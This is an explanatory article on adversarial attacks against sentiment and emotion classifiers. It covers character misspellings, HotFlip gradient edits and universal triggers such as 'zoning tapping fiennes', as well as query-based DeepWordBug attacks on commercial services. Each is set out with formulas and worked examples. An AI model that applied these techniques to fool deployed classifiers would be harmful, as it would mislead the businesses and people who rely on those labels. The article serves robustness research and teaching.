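# Adversarial attacks on sentiment and emotion classifiers

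## How a text gets a sentiment label, and what it means to attack it

Sentiment analysis automatically labels text by the attitude it expresses. A sentiment classifier assigns a polarity (positive, negative or, in some schemes, neutral). An emotion classifier picks from a list of named feelings such as anger, fear and joy. Companies run these programs on customer reviews and social media posts, and financial firms run them on the news. *Good Debt or Bad Debt* (Malo, Takala and colleagues, 2013) already described such "robo-readers" as a trend in finance.

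An adversarial attack on such a classifier is a small, deliberate change to a text that makes the classifier give the wrong label, while a person still reads the same feeling in it. The practice is older than the neural networks it now targets. Spammers have long misspelt words to get past mail filters while keeping the message legible, as Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) note in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*.

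### From characters to a label

Pruthi and colleagues attack film reviews such as "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". People call this review positive, but a computer receives it as a string of sixty characters.

A tokeniser splits text into units called tokens. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is a frequent target of these attacks. Its tokeniser splits text at spaces and punctuation, then looks up each word in a fixed list of about 30,000 entries. A word on the list becomes one token. For any other word, the tokeniser takes the longest entry that matches the beginning, then the longest that matches what follows, until it reaches the end of the word. In examples from *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020), "robustness" becomes "robust" and "ness", and "adversarial" becomes "ad", "vers", "aria" and "l".

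Each token then selects a vector, a row of several hundred numbers that training has adjusted. The layers of the network mix these vectors with one another, so that "downbeat" next to "beautiful" ends up with different numbers from "downbeat" in a complaint. At the end the network computes one score per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the review scores 2.0 for positive and −1.0 for negative. Then

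$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0} + e^{-1.0}} = \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 0.37} \approx 0.95$$

and the output is "positive". An edit that moved the scores to 0.2 and 0.9 would bring the probability of "positive" down to 0.33, and the label would flip. The attacker does not need the network to be confident in the wrong label. One score has to end up above the other.

The network learns to score text from examples that people have labelled, and a few collections recur throughout the research. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank holds sentences from film reviews. Its two-label version, SST-2, has 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. IMDB consists of whole film reviews, which are much longer. Malo and colleagues built the Financial PhraseBank from about 5,000 sentences in financial news and company press releases. Sixteen annotators with a business education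 marked them positive, negative or neutral from an investor's point of view, so "profit was 10 million" is neutral and "profit increased dramatically from last year" is positive, although neither expresses a feeling.

A common dataset for emotions is the collection of English Twitter messages associated with *CARER* (Saravia, Liu and colleagues, 2018). The copy on DagsHub, a site for sharing data, lists six labels: anger, fear, joy, love, sadness and surprise. Several of these emotions share a polarity, so an edit that turns sadness into fear changes the emotion label but leaves the polarity negative. Surprise has no fixed polarity.

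### Why one character matters

BERT's tokeniser keeps "boston" whole but splits "bosfon" into three tokens, bo, sf and on, an example from *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022). For the misspelling, the network receives three vectors learned from other words instead of the vector for the city. The same thing happens to words that carry a reviewer's opinion. Sun and colleagues changed "inspire" to "inspird", which BERT's tokeniser splits into ins, pi and rd. In the one-line review above, writing "beuatiful" for "beautiful" is enough to turn the label negative, and so is dropping the o from "downbeat".

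Many edits have almost no effect. The misspelling "robustnesss" still splits into "robust" and "ness", plus an extra "s". Sun and colleagues found that insertions harmed BERT least for this reason, and that keyboard typos such as "9wn" for "own" harmed it most.

Subword pieces are a compromise between two older designs. A word-level model has one vector per known word and a single "unknown" vector for everything else. A character-level model builds its representation letter by letter, without a word list. Pruthi and colleagues tested both on SST-2 with an attacker who could swap, drop, insert or mistype letters. The character-level model was less robust to these misspellings than the word-level model, even though most of the letters in a misspelled word are still there.

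| What the model takes in | Accuracy, no attack | One chosen edit | Two chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Subword pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

Counting the possible edits to the one-line review explains the result. The review has five words long enough for the attacker to edit. With 26 letters to insert and about five neighbouring keys for each mistyped letter, a single edit can produce roughly 1,200 different texts. A character-level model receives each of these as a different input, and the attacker needs it to misclassify only one. A word-level model discards most misspellings by replacing any word not on its list with "unknown", so it receives only about five different inputs, one for each long word, plus the occasional edit that happens to spell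 another word on the list.

BERT differs from the other three in much more than its tokens, so it is fairer to compare only those three, which share one older architecture. The ordering also depends on which classifier the attacker targets. Sun and colleagues chose typos against BERT and fed the same misspelt sentences to two other classifiers. The one with only word vectors fell from 85.4% to 79.0%, and the one that also had character information fell from 85.7% to 79.8%. Character information helped slightly there, presumably because the typos weren't chosen to exploit that classifier's weaknesses.

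Recent large language models handle broken words much better. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) made a tokeniser split text into single characters, then tested the models on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 93.0% of them, compared with 95.6% with normal tokens, but the smallest model in the family, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

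Misleading tokens did more damage than fragments. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a capital A after every character in maths problems, the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell to 3.2%, lower than when they inserted two letters. They traced this to the tokeniser, which merged the inserted letter with its neighbours into misleading tokens. The anomaly disappeared when they gave each character its own token. These results show that fragmentation alone need not defeat a large model, but they don't show how well a sentiment label survives a single carefully chosen edit.

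### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example has to meet two conditions. The model's label changes, and the label that people would give stays the same. Liu and colleagues write the requirement for a model H, an original text x with correct label y, and a changed text x′ as

$$H(x) = y, \qquad H(x') \neq y, \qquad \rho(x, x') \leq \epsilon$$

where ρ measures how far apart the two texts are and ε is the most the attacker may change. Human judgement appears nowhere in the formula. The limit on distance stands in for it, and it is an imperfect substitute. "The film is not worth seeing" and "The film is now worth seeing" differ by one letter, and a classifier that changes its label between them is doing its job.

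Other definitions refer to the human label directly. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, define attacks as "label-preserving modifications", and *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the original and the changed text the same true label in its notation. Human readers have to judge whether attacked texts meet that definition. Pruthi and colleagues found the sentiment intact in 48 of 50 attacked reviews, while the heavier edits of Liu and colleagues lowered human accuracy on Yelp reviews from 91.2% to 82.2%.

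The definition does not require the change to be invisible. An attacker can alter an image by amounts too small to see, but text comes in whole characters, and *Emoti-Attack* (Zhang, 2025) notes that people easily notice even minor edits. The exceptions are characters that look alike or take up no space. A reader may spot the typo in "beuatiful" and still know that the critic liked the film.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, a software library that reproduces 16 published attacks, treat every attack as a search with four parts:

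- a goal, which decides from the model's output whether the attack has succeeded;
- a set of allowed edits, such as swapping two letters or replacing a word with a synonym;
- constraints, which throw out edits that change the text too much;
- a search method, which decides what to try and in what order.

Pruthi and colleagues' attack fits this scheme. Its goal is to make the classifier give any wrong label. The allowed edits are swapping, dropping or inserting letters and mistyping keys. The constraints rule out changes to the first and last letters of words, to words under four letters and to common function words, because psycholinguistic studies suggest that people can read words with jumbled inner letters. For a single edit, the search tries every allowed change until one flips the label.

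Finding the best pair of edits takes a much larger search. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) defines the search space as all the texts that the allowed edits can produce and that satisfy the constraints. For two edits in different words of the sixty-character review, that is more than half a million texts. Pruthi and colleagues instead kept the single edit that had lowered the model's confidence most and then tried every edit on the remaining words, which takes about a thousand more attempts for this review. This method can miss a pair of edits that works only in combination, so their accuracy figures for two edits are upper bounds, and a more thorough search might reduce accuracy further.

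An attack may replace words with synonyms as well as misspell them. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a BERT classifier labeled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. After "Perfect" was changed to "Spotless", it labeled the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

The attacker's knowledge of the model also limits the search. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "white-box" for attacks in which the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the model's error. In a black-box attack, the attacker submits texts as queries and sees only the model's output. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can tell whether an edit has moved the text closer to the wrong label. If it returns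 only labels, most edits seem to do nothing until one succeeds.

Liu and colleagues compared attacks with and without access to the model's internals on IMDB reviews. Their white-box attack cut BERT's accuracy from 93.0% to 5.4% with an average of 8.5 queries per review. DeepWordBug, a black-box attack that also edits characters, needed 134 queries and cut accuracy only to 28.4%, while changing about the same amount of text. The difference in computation is probably smaller than the difference in queries, because the white-box attack runs 300 rounds of gradient computation per attempt, which the query count does not seem to include.

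An attack can also be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where only one particular wrong label does. The two are the same when there are only two labels. With six emotions, an untargeted attack on a joyful message can succeed with any of the other five labels, while a targeted attack might succeed only with "anger". The distinction could matter a lot in finance to an attacker who needs bad news to be labeled positive and gains little if it is labeled neutral.

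### Accidental typos and chosen ones

People often misspell words without meaning to attack a classifier. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025), a survey, separates unintentional misspellings from intentional ones, and even the intentional ones are often innocent, as when a writer stretches "wow" to a dozen letters for emphasis. Readers cope easily with most of these misspellings. Programs have done worse, but *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reports progress. In its review of tests on misspelt text, it identifies OpenAI's GPT-4 as the most robust model and close to human ability.

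Such tests mostly measure average harm. An attacker cares about the worst case, and the two can be very far apart. Suppose a model labels 1,199 of a review's 1,200 one-edit versions correctly. A random typo will almost never fool it, and an attacker who can search will fool it every time. Pruthi and colleagues define robustness accordingly:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\min_{s' \in A(s)} \mathbb{1}[C(s') = y]\right]$$

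Here A(s) is the set of edited versions of a sentence s that the attacker may use, C is the classifier, and the bracketed indicator equals 1 when the classifier's label is correct and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum, one wrong label on any edited version counts as a failure for the whole sentence. Replacing the minimum with an average gives the expected accuracy under random typos.

Sun and colleagues tested BERT on the SST development set and found that the effect of a typo depends heavily on which word contains it. Accuracy was 92.9% on clean text and 86.1% with one typo in a randomly chosen word. It fell to 69.0% when the typo was in the word with the largest gradient (70.3% in another table of the same paper), but only to 91.7% when it was in the word with the smallest gradient.

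Even the 86.1% figure probably overstates the harm of accidental typos, because the published algorithm tries several typos in the selected word and keeps the most damaging one. Only the choice of word seems to be random. Accuracy fell to 39.3% with ten typos in random words, which also suggests that the typos themselves were not random, since noise alone seems unlikely to push a two-label classifier so far below the 50% expected from guessing.

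In the same study, ten people had three seconds per sentence to spot typos in 100 sentences. When every sentence had one typo, they caught it in about 20 sentences if it was in a random word and about 16 if it was in the word that mattered most to BERT. With five typos per sentence, the figures were about 46 and 19. These results weaken the hope that human readers will notice an attack. However, part of the gap at five typos may arise because the gradient method tends to return to the same few words, which would leave fewer misspelt words to notice.

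### Counting edits and counting successes

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. The distance from "boston" to "bosfon" is 1 (a replacement), and so is the distance from "downbeat" to "dwnbeat" (a deletion). The distance from "beautiful" to "beuatiful" is 2, because swapping two neighbouring letters takes two edits, such as replacing each letter. Pruthi and colleagues count such a swap as one edit, so a "one-character attack" in one paper can have distance 2 in another.

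For a longer text, Liu and colleagues add up the distances of all the changed words. One of their examples is a Yelp post by a fan of the Steelers, an American football team. The altered post includes the phrase "still robk with six riigs, bacy" and changes "stating" to "staging". The total distance is 4, and the label changes from positive to negative. Their average total on IMDB was 23.4, far more than a typing slip would produce, even in a full-length review. The distance also doesn't measure how a change looks to a reader. "Cl0sed" and "clqsed" are equally far from "closed", but "cl0sed" is much easier to read.

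Two measures describe how well an attack works, and they have different denominators. Take 1,000 reviews, of which a classifier labels 900 correctly, and an attack that flips 630 of those 900. The attack success rate is the flipped share of the correctly labelled reviews, 630/900, or 70%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all reviews that are still correct afterwards, 270/1,000, or 27%. If the attacker leaves the 100 mislabelled reviews alone, then

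$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

which here is 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27. By the same arithmetic, BERT's fall from 90.3% to 45.8% under one chosen edit is a success rate of about 49%, and the word-level model's fall from 79.2% to 58.6% is one of about 26%.

The two measures can rank classifiers differently. If an attack changes 360 of a weaker classifier's 600 correct labels, its success rate is 60%, so that classifier looks sturdier than the one with a 70% rate against it. But the weaker classifier ends up with 240 correct labels, while the other has 270.

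Accuracy under attack and attack success rate both depend on the attack as well as the model. Morris and colleagues ran five attacks on one small SST-2 classifier with a clean accuracy of 77.3%. Its accuracy fell to 64.6% under a gradient-based word swap, 59.0% under their version of the misspelling attack by Pruthi and colleagues, 23.5% under DeepWordBug, and 2.2% under TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms. These results correspond to success rates from about 16% to 97% on the same sentences.

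## Choosing the edit from the model's gradient: HotFlip and universal triggers

The one-line film review in the previous section has roughly 1,200 one-character variants, and Pruthi and colleagues' attack submits them to the classifier one at a time. An attacker who has the model's parameters can estimate the effect of all of them at once. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) does this for a classifier that reads text character by character.

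### Scoring every edit with one gradient

Such a classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a row of numbers with one entry for each symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the current character is 1 and the rest are 0. Replacing the letter "a" with "b" therefore changes the entry for "a" from 1 to 0 and the entry for "b" from 0 to 1.

Let J be the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. For a classifier it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct label. A probability of 0.82 gives a loss of 0.2, and with two labels the output flips once the loss passes 0.69. The attacker wants to push J up. Backpropagation, the calculation that also drives training, gives the rate at which J would change if any single entry of any one-hot vector grew slightly. It covers the entries that hold 0 too, which means it covers letters that are not in the text.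 The estimated rise in loss from replacing a with b at position i is

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

The attacker computes this difference for every position and every letter, and picks the largest.

In this example, the word "good" appears in a positive review with a loss of 0.2, and the attacker may use only the letters f and m. The gradients below are invented.

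| Position | Gradient for current letter | Gradient for f | Gradient for m | Estimated rise with f | Estimated rise with m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (g) | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 (food) | 0.7 (mood) |
| 2 (o) | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 (gfod) | 0.6 (gmod) |
| 3 (o) | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 (gofd) | −0.3 (gomd) |
| 4 (d) | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 (goof) | 0.8 (goom) |

"Food" has the highest estimate, but Ebrahimi and colleagues reject any edit that produces a word in the vocabulary, because such an edit is more likely to change the meaning. That rules out "food", "goof" and "mood", and leaves "goom" as the best choice. Its predicted loss is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, a probability of 0.37 for "positive", so the attacker expects the label to flip.

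Testing every single-character replacement in a 200-character text with a 70-symbol alphabet would take 13,800 runs of the classifier, while the gradient method needs only one forward and one backward pass.

The same formula can score insertions and deletions if each is treated as a series of replacements. To insert an x after the f in "film", the attacker replaces i with x, l with i, m with l, and the blank after the word with m. The estimated rise is the sum of the four differences. Because a sum of four terms can easily be larger than a single term, the method divides each estimate by √(2N), where N is the number of replacements. The insertion in "film" therefore needs twice the raw estimate of a single replacement to score the same.

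### Several edits, and when the estimate misleads

HotFlip uses beam search to choose more than one edit. It keeps the best few texts, say ten, computes fresh gradients for each, extends all of them by one more edit, and again keeps the best ten. The score of a sequence is the sum of the estimates for its edits, each computed from the text after the previous edits. Beam search can keep an edit that looks mediocre alone but works well with a later one, whereas a greedy search would discard it because it keeps only the best text after each edit. With a beam of ten and twenty edits, the attacker needs about 200 forward and 200 backward runs. Testing every candidate edit by running the model, with the same beam, would take about 2.8 million forward runs for the 200-character text.

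The disadvantage of greedy search depends on the attack. Tsai, Yang and Chen (2019), in *Adversarial Attack on Sentiment Classification*, compared it with a white-box method they call Global Search on a classifier trained on IMDB reviews. Global Search produced stronger adversarial examples with less change to the text.

The estimate can also be wrong. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but changing "good" to "goom" replaces a whole letter, with no smaller step available. Suppose the loss between the two is 0.2 + 0.8t − 0.5t², as t goes from 0 to 1. The slope at the start is 0.8, as in the table, but the loss ends at 0.5. The probability of "positive" is then 0.61, so the review keeps its label. Suppose the loss on the path to "gmod" is 0.2 + 0.6t + 0.1t². This edit has a lower estimate, 0.6, but its loss ends at 0.9. The probability of "positive" drops to 0.41, and the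 label flips.

When a classifier is very confident, for example giving the correct label a probability of 0.999, the loss is almost flat, so the estimates are tiny for all edits, including those that would flip the label. The estimates may still be useful for ranking edits, even though their size predicts very little.

In practice the errors seem to matter little. Ebrahimi, Lowd and colleagues report in a conference poster on the method that the gradient-based attack needs one more character flip on average to fool the classifier, but runs much faster.

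### What HotFlip did to news items and film reviews

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip mainly on topic classification rather than sentiment. They trained a character-level network on AG's News, a collection of news items in four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. In a sentence about the centenary of the South African township Soweto, replacing "mood" with "mooP" changed the predicted label from world (57% confidence) to science and technology (95%).

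One-character successes like this are not typical. The attacker could change up to 10% of the characters and on average changed 4.18%, or about eight characters in a 200-character text. Within the 10% limit, beam search made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of the items, even when success required at least 90% confidence in the wrong label. About four in five of the chosen edits were replacements.

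When Ebrahimi and colleagues added HotFlip's altered examples to the training data, the attack success rate fell from 98.2% to 69.3%, so most attacks still succeeded. The error on clean text also fell slightly, from 8.3% to 7.7%. Training on random character changes instead lowered the success rate only to 95.6%. The training examples came from a quick version of the attack that chooses all its flips from a single gradient, while the test used the stronger beam search.

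HotFlip tested whether its edits preserve the label by having crowd workers classify 600 news items, half of them altered. The workers' median accuracy was 87.5% on clean items and 85.7% on altered ones. This is good evidence that the edits preserve topic but weaker evidence that they preserve sentiment, because many words in a news item point to its topic, while the polarity of a short review may depend on one adjective.

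For sentiment, HotFlip attacks a classifier that reads whole words, trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). It uses the same formula but swaps words instead of characters, which is far more likely to change what the text means. HotFlip therefore requires the two words to have similar vectors and the same part of speech, and it leaves function words alone. Under these rules, one or two swaps changed the classifier's label for only 41 sentences, about 2% of those it had labelled correctly. One of them was "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Changing "good" to "terrific" flipped the label, although the critic is still praising only the title.

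The low figure is probably due as much to the strict rules as to the classifier's robustness. TextFooler, the synonym attack in the previous section, flipped almost all of a different SST-2 classifier's correct predictions.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also looked at why character-level models are so easy to disturb. They took the vector that their news classifier builds for a word, made one edit to the word, and listed the words with the closest vectors. For "loral" (from "local"), the list included "moral" and "coral". For "taln" (from "talk"), it included "tall", "tale" and "talent", and for "owered" (from "lowered"), it included "powered" and "empowered". The character-level model gives each misspelling its own vector, which may lie closer to an unrelated word than to the original. They picked examples in which the original word was no longer among the five nearest, so the list doesn't show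 how often this happens. The examples are consistent with the character-level model's poor results in Pruthi and colleagues' tests.

### From one text to many

HotFlip starts over with each text. A phrase that pushes many texts towards the same label could save an attacker a lot of work, and gradients can help find one. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, computed gradients for every text in a training set, marked the words with the largest ones, and collected the words marked most often for each label as candidates for insertion into texts with a different label. One candidate for negative film reviews was "boring". A review of *Spider-Man* compared it favourably with the blockbusters of "last summer". Changing the phrase to "last boring summer" moved the classification from 97.8% positive to 90.2% negative, although "boring" describes the summer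 and leaves the reviewer's opinion of the film intact.

Their edits were hard to notice. They asked 23 students to classify 20 texts each, half of them altered, and to mark anything that looked tampered with. The students classified 94.2% of the originals and 94.8% of the altered texts correctly. The students marked 240 places, but only 12 of these were among the 594 real edits. But a person had to fit the phrases into each text, which took about 15 minutes.

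Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, removed the manual work. A universal trigger is a short string that an attacker puts in front of any text, unchanged, to obtain a chosen label. Formally, the search looks for the string that minimises the average loss for the target label ỹ over texts t from a dataset:

$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t))\right]$$

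Here f is the classifier and the semicolon joins the trigger to the text. HotFlip pushes up the loss for the correct label, while this targeted attack pushes down the loss for the chosen wrong one. For a three-word trigger that turns positive reviews negative, the search runs as follows:

1. Put "the the the" in front of every review in a batch of positive reviews.
2. Compute the loss for "negative" on each review, and average the gradients at each of the three trigger positions.
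3. At each position, use the average gradient to rank every word in the vocabulary by its estimated effect, and keep the best 20.
4. Try those words on the batch, keep the one with the lowest actual loss, and repeat with further batches until the trigger stops changing.

The ranking in step 3 scores a candidate word with vector e′ against the current word's vector e as

$$(e' - e)^{\top} \nabla_e \mathcal{L}$$

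and prefers the lowest value. This is HotFlip's difference of two gradients written in terms of word vectors, because the gradient for a one-hot entry equals that word's vector multiplied by the gradient at the vector. Step 4 guards against the errors of the linear estimate. Wallace and colleagues found that testing several candidates by their true loss, instead of trusting the top estimate, greatly improved the triggers. A wider beam made almost no difference for classification.

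They used a lexicon to exclude sentiment words, since otherwise the search could return "amazing" for negative reviews. For positive reviews in SST, the search against a recurrent network with word2vec vectors (one fixed vector per word) returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding those three words to the front of each review cut accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative reviews, the search returned "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. They found the triggers on the development set and measured these drops on the test set, so the triggers also work on reviews not used in the search. A one-word trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and a ten-word trigger cut it to 13%.

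An attacker who has such a string can use it without access to the model, and can share it with people who know nothing about gradients. Blocking known triggers would probably not help for long. Searches from different starting points ended with similar losses, which suggests that many effective triggers exist.

They also attacked a classifier built on ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes a word's vector from its characters and its context. ELMo has no fixed list of word vectors to rank, so they searched over characters, starting from "aaaa". Prepending "u^{b" cut accuracy on positive texts from 89.1% to 51.5%, and prepending "m&s~" cut accuracy on negative texts from 90.1% to 52.2%. Each change has an edit distance of 5, counting the space after the string, and "u^{b" expresses no opinion to a human reader. They did not report how a random four-character string performs, so it isn't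 clear how much of the drop depends on these particular characters.

### The trouble with sentiment words

A trigger is informative only if the search excludes sentiment words. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, reran the search on SST and obtained "sucks lifeless lifeless". They then tried to make triggers more natural by filtering on parts of speech and favouring strings to which a language model assigns high probability, and obtained "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A reader who sees that phrase at the start of a glowing review could reasonably doubt that the review is positive, so the trigger may not meet the second condition for an adversarial example.

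*MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) finds triggers without using real reviews. It first generates artificial texts that the classifier labels with high confidence, then searches for a trigger on those texts. The search used the same lexicon as Wallace and colleagues to exclude sentiment words but still returned "useless endurance useless", which shows how hard such words are to keep out.

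| String in front of positive SST reviews | Source | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| zoning tapping fiennes | Wallace and colleagues | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| useless endurance useless | Singla and colleagues | 93.6% | 9.6% |
| sucks lifeless lifeless | Arockiaraj and colleagues | 91.0% | 8.6% |
| pointless sooooo lifeless (best of a random sample) | Arockiaraj and colleagues | 91.0% | 11.3% |
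| bad bad bad (chosen by hand) | Arockiaraj and colleagues | 91.0% | 37.8% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the classifiers differ. But once sentiment words were available, the random sample did almost as well as the gradient search, which suggests that much of the drop in the lower rows comes from ordinary insults. The first row is more surprising, although its trigger caused the smallest drop of the three gradient-based ones.

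Even a clean lexicon omits words that express no opinion but often appear alongside one. "Comedy" states no judgement, but Arockiaraj and colleagues list it with "good" and "funny" as the three most frequent words in positive SST reviews, once common words are removed. "Comedy comedy blutarsky" may work partly because the classifier has learned to associate "comedy" with positive reviews. Wallace and colleagues demonstrated this kind of shortcut on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their trigger words for that task were mostly the ones most strongly associated with a label in the training data.

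Singla and colleagues' trigger for negative reviews is better evidence that an attacker doesn't need data. The trigger, "compassionately hickenlooper gaghan", is mostly surnames, and it cut accuracy from 80.3% to 8.1%. It also cut the accuracy of an ELMo-based classifier on negative reviews from 86.9% to 35%, although that classifier wasn't used to find the trigger.

### Triggers on newer models

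All of these sentiment classifiers are recurrent networks that predate BERT's rise, and results on later models are mixed. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (Subhash, Bialas and colleagues, 2023) ran the 2019 search against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Five tokens cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and on negative ones from 92.4% to 10%. These drops are larger than the original ones, but the description of the experiment does not mention excluding sentiment words, and the table above shows how much excluding them could change the results.

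The search did much worse against a small language model that labels a review by answering a prompt. In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) used it to find a four-token suffix for Qwen2-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The suffix did not change the model's accuracy on SST-2. The comparison put the older method at a disadvantage because it required one suffix to work on five tasks, and a suffix tuned for sentiment alone might have done better.

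Their own method met the same requirement and lowered accuracy from 91% to about 74%. During the search, each position in the suffix holds a blend of all tokens rather than a single one, and the gradient gradually adjusts the proportions. At the end, the attacker keeps the token with the largest share. The search also excludes the label words. The resulting suffixes look like "dash OleDb dangling haste". When the prompt included four solved examples, accuracy fell from 76% to about 46%.

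The same suffix lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-1.5 from 71% to about 42% without any search on that model. It had almost no effect on a third model, TinyLlama, but TinyLlama started at 45%, worse than guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose. These models are very small by current standards, so the drops are weak evidence of how the attack would affect sentiment labels from the largest ones.

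Universal strings still work on at least one recent commercial system. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a developer's answer options instead of writing text. They had no gradients, so they mutated a short suffix at random and kept the versions that moved the probabilities most. Using only ten documents per dataset, they found suffixes that flipped an average of 43% of the documents not used in the search, while a neutral note of the same kind flipped none. They barred words that name the subject of the question, much as Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words. Most of the questions were about topics, such as whether a news item concerns sport, so it is unclear how well a polarity label would resist the attack.

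## Misspelling reviews to fool commercial services: DeepWordBug and TextBugger

Companies such as Google and Amazon sell sentiment classification as an online service that takes in a text and returns a label, usually with a confidence score. The model stays on the company's servers, so an attacker can't compute gradients as HotFlip does, but can change one word, resubmit the text and see how far the score moves. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, built the DeepWordBug attack on this idea. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *TextBugger*, refined it and attacked ten sentiment systems, most of them commercial.

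### Ranking words without gradients

Gao and colleagues propose four ways to score how much a word matters. Let F be the model's confidence in the correct label for a text with words x₁ to xₙ. The Replace-1 score is the drop in confidence when the attacker replaces a word with one that the model doesn't know:

$$R1S(x_i) = F(x_1, \ldots, x_i, \ldots, x_n) - F(x_1, \ldots, x_i', \ldots, x_n)$$

Against a word-level model, any string of letters outside the vocabulary will do for x′. The temporal head score uses only the start of the text, up to and including the word. The temporal tail score uses only the rest of the text, from the word onwards:

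$$THS(x_i) = F(x_1, \ldots, x_i) - F(x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

$$TTS(x_i) = F(x_i, \ldots, x_n) - F(x_{i+1}, \ldots, x_n)$$

The combined score is THS + λ·TTS, where the attacker sets the weight λ.

The numbers in this example are all invented. A word-level classifier labels the review "Good cast but awful film" negative with a confidence of 0.90. It gives an empty text 0.50, and λ is 1.

| Word | Confidence with the word unknown | Replace-1 | Head | Tail | Combined |
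|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.98 | −0.08 | −0.40 | −0.08 | −0.48 |
| cast | 0.91 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| but | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| awful | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 1.15 |
| film | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

"Awful" ranks first and "but" second on all four scores. "Good" has negative scores because it lowers the classifier's confidence in the label "negative", so misspelling it would raise that confidence. The attacker deletes a letter from "awful" and submits "Good cast but awfl film". Confidence falls to 0.56, but the label stays negative. The attacker then also misspells "but" and submits "Good cast buut awfl film". Confidence falls to 0.38, the label flips to positive, and the attacker stops. With Replace-1, the attack takes eight queries: one for the original review, five for the ranking and two for the edits.

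The published DeepWordBug algorithm uses queries only to rank the words. It then edits them in that order until the total edit distance reaches a set limit. Because it doesn't check the label after each edit, it can keep misspelling words after the label has flipped.

The attack makes four kinds of edit, choosing the letters at random. "Team" can become "Taem" (a swap), "Texm" (a substitution), "Tem" (a deletion) or "Tezam" (an insertion). A word-level model treats nearly all such misspellings as the same unknown word, so the kind of edit hardly matters. Swaps do a little worse when the total edit distance is limited, because each one has an edit distance of 2.

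### DeepWordBug on Amazon and Yelp reviews

Gao and colleagues trained a word-level and a character-level network on several collections, including Amazon and Yelp reviews with two labels. This is the accuracy on those reviews after edits with a total distance of up to 30:

| Reviews and model | No attack | Random words | Largest gradient | Replace-1 | Head | Tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
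| Amazon, words | 95.5% | 93.9% | 86.9% | 40.7% | 58.5% | 42.6% | 36.2% |
| Yelp, words | 95.9% | 95.4% | 88.4% | 37.8% | 70.2% | 34.5% | 46.2% |
| Amazon, characters | 95.2% | 93.4% | 84.3% | 46.4% | 91.6% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| Yelp, characters | 95.3% | 91.2% | 84.8% | 42.8% | 86.5% | 71.9% | 71.1% |

Thirty misspellings barely affect the word-level model when placed in random words, but have a success rate of about 62% on Amazon and 64% on Yelp when placed in well-chosen ones. Replace-1 is the only score that works well against both kinds of model. On versions of the same collections with five labels instead of two, the word-level model's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 16.3% on Amazon and from 64.7% to 20.8% on Yelp.

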